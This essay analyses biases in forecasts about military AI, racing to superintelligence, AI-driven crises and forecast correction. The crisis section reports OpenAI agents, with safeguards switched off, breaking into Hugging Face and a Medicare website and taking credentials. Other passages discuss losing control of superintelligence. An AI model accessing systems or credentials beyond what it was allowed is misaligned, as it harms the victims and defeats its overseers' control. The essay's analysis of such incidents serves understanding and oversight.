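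The systems mostly failed in situations unlike those they were trained on. In one test, a program had learned to recognise a single missile seen at an angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Another system, on a robotic tank, marked a tree the same way it had just marked a person. Marines evaded a third system by hiding under cardboard boxes, carrying a small tree or turning somersaults. Lin concludes that people should judge military AI case by case. His examples do not compare start-ups with traditional contractors, so they cannot show whether the new companies forecast more honestly. Current systems may do much better than the ones in these tests.

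### Too much soon, too little later

Institutions that promise too much from a technology in the short run often expect too little from it in the long run. Lin cites Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, which describes this pattern in people generally. Early forecasts concentrate on direct uses, many of which fail because supporting technology is missing. Indirect uses appear later and are harder to foresee. Electricity, for example, was little used as a weapon itself, but it changed warfare through radio, radar and computers.

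GPS, the satellite navigation system, had many doubters in the 1970s. Government auditors criticised it in 1977 because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was hard to use. GPS is now in nearly every American military vehicle and weapon that moves, and commanders worry about depending on it too much.

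Incentives could help to make forecast dates too early for a technology's first promised uses (a negative signed error) and too late for its wider effects (a positive one). A programme manager needs a promise that will win the next budget, but few people's careers depend on what the technology will do in thirty years.

The evidence for the long-run half of Amara's law is weaker, because people remember the technologies that succeeded. Lin notes that we hear little today about innovations that proved not to be worth the trouble. A list of every military technology that had doubters in the 1970s would include some that the doubters were right about, and GPS would look less typical.

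## The claim that a lead in AI will be decisive, and who gains from it

Some forecasters expect AI to be an exception to the fallacy of the last move, because the leading country could pull ahead faster than its rivals could respond. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this view in "Situational Awareness". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from his statements and those of other supporters. The paper is not neutral, since one co-author, Andrea Miotti, has helped write proposals for putting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under international control.

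### From automated research to military power

The argument begins with AI systems that can do most or all AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on how many skilled people a company can hire. This assumes that the main limit on research is a shortage of skilled people, rather than computing power, electricity or the time experiments take. Supporters answer that AI could also design better chips and speed up their production, although this would still require building factories.

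Once AI does the research, better AI produces still better AI, and progress accelerates. This assumes that AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. If each advance takes twice as much work as the one before but makes the systems only 50 percent more productive, progress slows.

Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI might go from roughly human level to well beyond it in a few months. A small lead would then grow into a large gap. This assumes that rivals can't use those months to copy the leader, steal its models or speed up their own progress in the same way.

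Finally, the country with the better AI turns it into power. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concluded that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". For that to happen, the country has to turn its software into large numbers of working weapons before its lead runs out, and it has to keep control of its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues treat the belief that it can keep control as the main difference between people who expect domination and people who expect extinction.

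Someone who gives each of these five assumptions a 70 percent chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵). A government might reasonably prepare for a risk of that size, but it should not plan as though the outcome were certain.

### When a few months would matter

Fast progress does not by itself widen a leader's relative advantage. Suppose capability on some scale doubles every four months, and a follower always trails the leader by four months. The absolute gap keeps growing, but the follower stays at half the leader's level. The ratio widens only if the doublings get faster.

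A simple formula for this makes the rate of progress proportional to the square of capability. If the leader's capability after t months is 1/(4 − t), the follower's is 1/(8 − t), and

leader ÷ follower = (8 − t) / (4 − t).

The table compares this ratio with the ratios under slower kinds of growth.

| Months from now | Capability rises by equal amounts | Capability doubles every four months | Each doubling is faster than the last |
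|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 9 |

No real system would follow the formula to four months, where it gives infinite capability, because chips and electricity would run out first. But a single speed-up could also open a large gap. If progress became ten times as fast, four months would contain ten doublings instead of one. The leader would be about a thousand times as capable as the follower (2¹⁰ = 1,024) by the time the follower reached the same speed-up. A forecast of a decisive lead therefore depends on how sharply progress accelerates and how long rivals take to follow.

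### Whether a large gap would defeat nuclear weapons

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and ask what that would require. Military capability would have to leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. The leader would also have to remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, because a country that would win an all-out war may still refuse to fight if it would lose a major city.

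The attacker's defences would therefore have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival had 300 warheads and AI gave the attacker a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure, suggesting in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. If so, nobody has good reason to be confident in Fearon's conclusion or in Aschenbrenner's.

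A mistaken forecast could be dangerous too. Satellites ended fears of a missile gap by making it possible to count launchers. Nobody can count AI capability that way, and Rendall and colleagues think this makes overconfidence on both sides more likely. A government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might also be quicker to fire in a crisis.

### How rivals could keep up

A lead in AI may have to be large to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this by treating AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country may need to reach level 30 to defeat a rival at level 15, and a rival at level 29 could still defend itself. Supporters of racing seem to expect instead that, at some level, a country will be able to defeat any rival one level below.

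Followers also have advantages. Each further gain requires a larger increase in computing power and data than the last, so pushing the frontier forward can be harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that these advantages might disappear if AI discovered a series of more efficient training methods, each leading quickly to the next.

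Theft of a model could erase a lead at once. On a five-level scale of computer security, only the top level can withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most estimates put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to four or five. A thief would still need the chips to run the stolen model and the skill to improve it.

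A rival that could not catch up might attack instead. Katzke and Futerman think a country could race without a serious risk of this only if its rivals failed to understand what superintelligence would mean, the project stayed secret, or the rivals thought they might still win. The last case requires a close race, so the risk of attack would be lowest when the country was least certain to win.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would readily go to war over a data centre. Many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looked harmless would be hard to justify. The researchers think an attack would become more likely if AI progress were clearly accelerating. In that case, belief that a lead will be decisive could help prevent it from being decisive, because the leader's rivals would be most willing to interfere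 once they held that belief.

Armies and economies may also absorb AI too slowly for a short lead to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and thought AI was unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly. A country might gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from inventing it. Company leaders have already overestimated how quickly AI would spread through ordinary work, which is a reason to take this objection seriously.

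### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

A lead can be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, but that is also when its developers are most likely to lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is. They point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner too. Even if it stayed under control, the people running it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

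Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion because he thought a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work, while a country in a close race could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China does not attack first and the American government wants to use its lead that way, which they doubt.

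Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a country a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing then gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. To allow for the risk of catastrophe, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but that is still more than the 0 a country gets if only its rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends on a country being able to influence its rival.

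Suppose the rival races with probability r if we race and s if we hold back. Racing is worth 4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r, and holding back is worth 3(1 − s) = 3 − 3s. Holding back is better when

r − s > 1/3,

that is, when our racing would raise the chance of the rival racing by more than a third. The exact threshold means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach weight only to the order of the payoffs.

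Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a country does worse by racing alone than if both countries hold back, because the winner might provoke a war or lose control of its AI. A country would then race only if it expected its rival to. If this argument is right, the most consequential forecast in the debate is whether China is racing, and someone who exaggerates the likelihood could help push China into racing.

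### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of the AI race and concludes that actors associated with the US created and promoted almost all of the story that China is trying to get there first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examined that story in an April 2026 paper, "When the Chips Are Down". They trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race since 2017 and what policies the companies wanted. Lu's companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, draws largely on the paper. It follows the idea through advertisements, testimony, policy submissions, political spending and the movement of people between companies and government, then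 compares it with Chinese policy documents and the views of China specialists.

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aims include using AI across industry, raising growth and coping with demographic change. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Investment is also much smaller than in the United States. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

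This is good evidence against a large, open state programme but weaker evidence about intentions, because a government that planned to race might not announce it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and a chip shortage could explain their smaller spending just as well as a lack of interest could. American behaviour is mixed too. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

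### What companies asked for

The companies' requests are public. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025. OpenAI's submission to the White House that year mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules for training data.

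Other companies wanted government money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, made a similar case for a larger Pentagon budget. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI later received defence awards with a ceiling of $200 million. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the merging of economic and security aims as a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them state support, perhaps from several countries.

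Officials repeat the argument. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to regulate developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements in which Sam Altman and Anthropic also present AI as an international contest.

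US officials have used the AI race to justify opposite policies. Officials under President Biden tried to deny China advanced chips, partly because they feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Officials under President Trump used the race to argue for lighter regulation and for selling American technology as widely as possible. This suggests that people can use the idea of a race to support whatever policy they already want, although people who sincerely believe in a race can also disagree about how to win it.

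### What lobbying can and cannot prove

Public records show what companies asked for and often what they paid, but not whether a company's interest produced its belief or whether officials would have chosen differently without the lobbying. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also selected cases in which companies invoked China. To measure how much the companies' interests mattered, they would need to compare those cases with ones in which companies had as much to gain but did not mention a race.

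The closest thing to evidence of strategic misrepresentation comes from The New Yorker, which reported that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", but that judgement does not establish what Altman believed.

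Zuckerberg's change of tone on China is weak evidence that his interests biased his forecasts. Two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competition, he jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His interests had changed by the time of the warning, but China had also published its plan to become a world leader in AI, which could have changed his view. The jog also didn't express a prediction that could be compared with his later warning.

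A company raising money has a more direct reason to predict a lasting lead. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's claim, in a pitch deck, that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Investors pay more for a permanent lead than for one that lasts until a competitor's next release. Motivated reasoning would be hard to avoid when seeking investment, but Anthropic's founders may have believed the claim before they needed the money.

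Shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund cannot explain the paper's forecast unless he was already planning to start one when he wrote it. The fund gives him a financial reason not to revise the forecast, although it would profit from an AI building boom even if no country gained a decisive lead.

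Security institutes gain influence and grants when officials think a technology will decide the balance of power. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt and staffed largely by industry insiders called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Schmidt's later organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, appears to have helped shape the Biden administration's views. So do RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded.

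But the funder does not predict the conclusion well. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive appeared in a RAND volume. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Lu's criticism of the race and disclosed the connection. Critics of racing have interests too, since people who study international cooperation become more important when governments want to cooperate. The three papers against racing are not independent, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote or co-wrote two of them, and the later of those cites the third.

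### Who gains when people play down the race

Chip exporters have the opposite interest from companies that want to keep China behind. Selling advanced chips to a rival would be reckless if the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, but it looks like a way to win if AGI is far away and victory means having the most customers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology.

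Some of Trump's officials have taken the same side. David Sacks, while White House AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own chips. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". An industry group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. The Chinese government wants access to the chips, so it has a reason to deny that it is racing.

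Anthropic supports the controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls the company's position incoherent, because limiting dangerous models worldwide would require China's cooperation while Anthropic wants to deny China chips. The position would be consistent if the plan were to secure a lead first and then bargain from strength, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but that plan depends on the lead lasting long enough to use in bargaining.

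Chip sellers and some model sellers make claims that suit their interests, as we would expect if those interests biased their forecasts. But companies may also emphasise different parts of the same uncertain evidence without misjudging any of it. A better test would be whether Nvidia's executives predict a later date for AGI in public than in the private forecasts they use to plan production.

### How long leads have lasted

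So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI counts 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026 at the top of its capability index, which combines scores from many tests. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks. Epoch also estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months.

These figures are evidence against the claim that a lasting lead already exists. They also don't support the claim in Anthropic's pitch deck, although the later generations of models it referred to have barely begun to appear. Competitors have evidently reached each new level quickly, whether by copying, hiring from one another or making the same discoveries independently.

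The index is a limited measure of competition between countries. First place can change when scores are almost equal, so frequent changes do not show how large the gaps were. One American company overtaking another does not alter the national lead. The lag of open models is a rough guide to what followers can do, since some of the best known, such as DeepSeek's, are Chinese, but it does not measure China's position. An index also cannot include models that developers keep secret.

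The record up to June 2026 is mainly evidence about a world in which people still do much of the research and companies sell what they build, so it doesn't refute a claim about what will happen once AI does most AI research. A seven-week lead is short because rivals have easily made up seven weeks of progress. If progress were ten times faster, seven weeks would contain well over a year of progress at the old rate. The leader might also stop releasing its best models, and rivals could then no longer learn from those models' answers.

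That world may already be changing, since METR found that AI was speeding up development inside Anthropic. If automation lets a leader pull away, leaders should stay at the top of the index longer as AI takes over more of the research, and open models should fall further behind. If neither happens even when AI is doing most of the research, rivals are probably accelerating too, and forecasters should lower their odds of a decisive lead.

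## How fast AI crises are expected to unfold, and how fast recent ones did

In May 2026 the Australian government warned its agencies that advanced AI was shortening attacks from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The warning, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, predicted a "vulnerability storm" as AI sped up the consequences of old weaknesses. The next month an AI agent broke into a government website, and the government did not find out until September. The warning was about the speed of attacks, which is only one part of how quickly a crisis unfolds.

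### Five stages of a crisis

Onset runs from the first harmful act until the main damage is done. Detection comes when someone able to respond notices. Disclosure comes when whoever knows tells the people affected, and later the public. Containment means the harm has stopped and nobody can repeat it the same way. The political response includes inquiries, hearings and new laws. These stages can overlap or change order, since a victim may contain an attack before learning who carried it out.

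A forecast of a "fast" crisis can be right about how quickly the crisis starts but wrong about how long the later stages take. Suppose the onset takes one day, detection 30, disclosure 20, containment 9 and the political response 90, one after another. If AI cuts the onset to an hour and the other stages don't change, the crisis shortens from 150 days to just over 149.

### How exercises build in speed

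Governments and companies rehearse crises in tabletop exercises, in which people play officials or executives and respond to invented events. These exercises compress months into a few hours. If a four-hour exercise covers a year in eight turns, each half-hour turn represents about six and a half weeks, and the organisers need an event in every turn that forces a decision. They leave out the weeks when officials wait for a reply or argue about whose job it is. They also tell players what has happened, which removes the period when nobody knows what is going on.

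Sponsors add to the pressure. A ministry that pays for an exercise wants a lesson it can act on, and it has little to report if the players wait and the problem fades. The exercise's timetable can then resemble military planners' forecasts of short wars, because it suits the people who drew it up.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, teams act for governments and AI companies. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators' observations of players cannot show how long a real agreement would take to negotiate or to fail.

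Organisers can reply that an exercise tests decisions and does not forecast, and that a slow one would waste participants' time. A fire drill, after all, is useful even when nobody expects a fire that day. This is a good defence as long as nobody treats the pace of play as evidence, but that mistake is easy to make. "AI 2027", a scenario with dates in it, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Exercises can suggest what a government might do next, but they cannot confirm how soon it would act, because the designers set the pace.

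### Hugging Face: hours to attack, weeks to explain

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July 2026. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. A forecast that such an attack would last hours would therefore have been roughly right.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It suspected an AI agent but did not yet know whose, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, partly by luck. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI published its full report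 on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment the same day.

The onset looks much slower from an earlier starting point. Metz and Stone report that by 26 May, 46 days before the attack, an OpenAI team had noticed that agents under test were reaching the internet. Willison adds that on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI, and the company cancelled the credentials they had taken. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. People had several weeks to notice the danger, although anyone who looks only at the 13 hours may conclude that they had no time to intervene.

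### Medicare: 84 days before anyone told the government

The Australian case began earlier and took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files behind a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next.

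OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the incident on 24 September.

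The first reports also got the date wrong. KBIA quoted Albanese as saying the breach happened on 18 July. A forecaster who used that date would have counted 54 days between the breach and OpenAI telling the government, which is 30 days too few.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". But the review only recommended that officials consider reporting deadlines, and it created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI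 Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027.

The table counts days from the start of each breach, 11 July for Hugging Face and 18 June for Medicare.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Days 0–2, much of it within 13 hours | Day 0 |
| Detection | Victim: by day 5; OpenAI traces it to its agents: day 9 | OpenAI: by day 55; victim: day 85 |
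| Disclosure | Public: day 5; OpenAI's role public: day 10 | Government: day 84; public: day 98 |
| Containment | Around day 10 | Website closed by day 98 |
| Political response | Renewed calls for curbs by day 46 | Hearing: day 110; recommendations accepted: day 145 |

In both cases the attack happened quickly but took a long time to explain. Someone who expects AI crises to be fast could answer that this combination is the danger. The 84 days before OpenAI told the government were long enough for about 155 consecutive 13-hour intrusions. That is a strong argument for detecting attacks sooner, but it does not show that a crisis will be over before anyone can respond.

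The slow political response is weaker evidence of how fast a government would respond to a worse crisis. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. A government would presumably act faster if hospitals had lost power, but these two cases cannot show how much faster.

### Who gains by disclosing early or late

Hugging Face had reason to speak early. Its customers trust it with their data, and announcing an intrusion looks better than having someone else reveal it. The attack also helped its case for open models. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need wide access to nearly the best AI tools "within hours or even minutes", according to WTOP News. The Australian warning had said that agencies did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves. Wolf may be right, since Hugging Face had just used a Chinese model to fight off the attack, but his view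 of how fast defenders must act also serves his company's interests.

OpenAI attributed its delay in the Medicare case to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a reasonable explanation, because a false alarm would have wasted officials' time, but Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to notify people even with partial information.

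The delay also kept an embarrassing case out of view. On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting AI misbehaviour, along with six examples. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the Medicare case was not among them. The framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", which is defensible because publishing a weakness before its owner has repaired it could help attackers. But the rule also means that the incidents most damaging to a company's reputation tend to appear last. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI waited in order to protect its reputation.

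A simple calculation shows when self-interest favours silence. Let D be the cost to a company of disclosing an incident, L the cost if outsiders discover that it kept quiet, and p the chance that they will. A company that considers only these costs will disclose when

pL > D, or p > D/L.

If a company would lose 10 units by disclosing (D) and 40 by getting caught (L), it should disclose only if it sees more than a 25 percent chance of discovery. A legal penalty that raises L to 200 lowers the threshold to 5 percent. Protecting companies that report promptly also lowers the threshold, by reducing D. Australia is expected to offer some protection of this kind, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

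The chance of discovery seems to have been low in the Medicare case. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, which counts against the view that companies always hide what they can. But Hugging Face had already brought the company under scrutiny, so getting caught hiding the breach would have done it more harm.

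The formula omits an earlier choice about how hard to look for incidents. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review possible incidents. A law that punished companies only for hiding incidents they knew about would reward those that never searched. An employee who reports a problem may delay a product that colleagues want to launch. Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI fired him partly over a security memo could make others hesitate to report problems, whether or not it is true.

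In 2023, American regulators adopted a rule that gave listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. Such a deadline makes companies report sooner once they have decided, but it also gives them a reason to delay the decision.

Governments have mixed interests too. Albanese's inquiry had to examine why Australia's own security agencies had missed the breach, and Information Age found that government staff worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The full rapid review remains unpublished, apparently for national security reasons. Yet the breach also strengthened the government's case for new AI laws. The prime minister's department, which led the review, set out to judge whether existing penalties deter such incidents, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. An agency may therefore want to play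 down its own failure while stressing the danger that justifies new powers.

### What forecasters learn from a partial record

Forecasters can count only the incidents they know about, and they learn first about those that are detected quickly. Suppose half of all incidents are detected within a week and the other half after a year. Six months after a group of incidents, forecasters will know only about the half detected within a week. A forecaster who used only those cases would expect detection to be far faster than it is.

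A new search can also make old incidents look like a sudden surge. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it began reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack, and The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If a forecaster plotted those incidents by disclosure date, AI misbehaviour would seem to have risen sharply in the second half of 2026, partly because OpenAI had started looking for it.

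Companies influence how people classify an incident as well as when they hear of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of AI pursuing a task in ways its developers did not intend. The social scientist Hannes Cools objected to saying the AI had acted on its own, because people had chosen to switch off its safeguards. A forecaster who accepts OpenAI's later account will count the attack as evidence about how AI behaves. If Cools is right, the attack is also evidence about companies' testing practices, which could improve quickly without any change in the technology.

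Two incidents are too few to give a typical duration for any stage, especially since both involved one company's internal models running without their usual safeguards. People also contained both incidents, and OpenAI found no sign that the Medicare agent had kept access. An agent that hid and returned might cause most of its damage after the first day. The record also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected, so detection may take longer than the longest time recorded.

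## Methods for correcting biased forecasts, and their limits

### Fixing the date of the reward

Impatient forecasters overstate the chance of events that can happen early, because they are paid sooner if the answer is an early "yes". Hoga and Lehmann think the best remedy in most fields is to score everyone on a date set in advance. For example, an organiser asks whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January, rather than when it will invade, and pays nobody before that date even if the answer becomes clear months earlier. Impatience then reduces every possible reward by the same proportion, so forecasters again do best by reporting their honest probability.

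The Metaculus data support delaying the reward only indirectly. Forecasts of fixed-date events, such as elections, were well calibrated, but those events could not have happened early. Hoga and Lehmann did not test whether delaying the reward works for events that could happen early.

Asking about a single date also discards information. Suppose two forecasters both see a 60 percent chance that AI will manage a company's accounts without help by January 2032. One expects this to happen in 2027 or not at all, and the other expects it in 2031. They give the same answer, although the company should prepare differently for each forecast. Asking about several dates recovers some of this information. If a forecaster answers 20 percent for January 2028 and 50 percent for January 2030, she sees a 30 percent chance that it will happen in 2028 or 2029, but the organiser cannot tell which year she thinks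 is likelier. To recover her whole distribution, the organiser would have to ask and score dozens of questions.

Long timelines make it harder to choose a closing date for a question. Forecasters have little reason to work today on a question that closes in 2045, but one that closes next year provides little evidence about the 2040s. Organisers also can't postpone rewards they don't control, such as the attention a commentator gains on the day a predicted breakthrough happens.

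The first of three alternatives that Hoga and Lehmann discuss is to make later rewards larger. For someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a reward paid after ten years has to be about 2.7 times as large as one paid today to be worth the same (e^(0.1 × 10)). But organisers seldom know anyone's discount rate. If they assume 10 percent and the true rate is 20 percent, the forecaster still gains by exaggerating the chance of an early event. If the true rate is 5 percent, the late rewards are too large, and she gains by naming a date that is too late.

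An organiser could instead offer no reward. This removes a reason to distort the forecast, but it also gives people less reason to work on it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people who weren't rewarded for accuracy made worse forecasts than people who were. Withholding money also doesn't remove the incentive to build a reputation, and forecasters on Metaculus were competing mainly for reputation points.

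### Adjusting a stated forecast

The third alternative is to correct forecasts afterwards. Hoga and Lehmann's fitted model implies a simple rule for events that can happen early:

estimated frequency = 0.9375 × stated probability − 0.041.

The correction turns a stated 36.4 percent into 0.341 − 0.041 = 0.30, or 30 percent. Impatience can account for only about half of that 6.4-point reduction, because the same forecasters gave 32.9 percent to fixed-date events that occurred 30 percent of the time, and that 2.9-point excess has nothing to do with early rewards.

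The rule describes average forecasters on one platform, who mostly forecast a few months ahead. It fails at the extremes, where it turns a stated 4 percent into a negative probability and a stated 99 percent into 89 percent.

The rule would often have made recent AI forecasts less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, it would have lowered the experts' probability of AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 from 8.6 to 3.9 percent. AI reached that standard, so their Brier score would have worsened from 0.84 to 0.92. Because the rule lowers every forecast, it worsens the score whenever the event happens. Correcting a date forecast for impatience means moving the date later. The expert panel's forecast for hard programming problems was already about five years too late, so the correction would have increased the error.

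The adjustment fails here because any impatience offset part of a larger error in the opposite direction. A better correction would start from a source's total past error, whatever caused it.

### Weighting sources by their past errors

The table shows how this could work for an imaginary company leader and an imaginary panel, each with four past forecasts. The analyst subtracts each source's average signed error from its new forecast. The analyst then weights each source in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its spread (the standard deviation of its errors), so the steadier source counts for more.

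| | Company leader | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | 6 months too early (−6) | 12 months too late (+12) |
| Spread of errors | 4 months | 8 months |
| New forecast | 12 months from now | 42 months from now |
| Corrected forecast | 18 months | 30 months |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

The combined forecast is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 30 = 20.4 months, while a plain average of the two original forecasts gives 27.

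Four forecasts are far too few for this. The 95 percent margin of error on the panel's average is nearly 13 months either way, so its forecasts may be unbiased or may run two years late on average. The leader's record is also consistent with zero bias, and the difference between the two spreads could easily be due to chance. The errors are probably correlated too. If each pair has a correlation of 0.8, the four forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

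A careful analyst would therefore correct for only part of the past error. Suppose sources' true leans typically differ from zero by about 6 months. The standard error of the panel's average is 8/√4 = 4 months, so the best correction is

12 × 6² / (6² + 4²) ≈ 8 months

instead of 12. If the four errors are worth only 1.2 independent ones, the best correction falls to about 5 months.

Corrections also become outdated when forecasters adjust their own estimates. If a panel notices that its past dates were too late, it will give earlier ones next time, and an analyst who still subtracts the old error will correct the same mistake twice. Published researchers moved their median date for high-level machine intelligence more than a decade earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a correction based on their older answers would soon have been obsolete.

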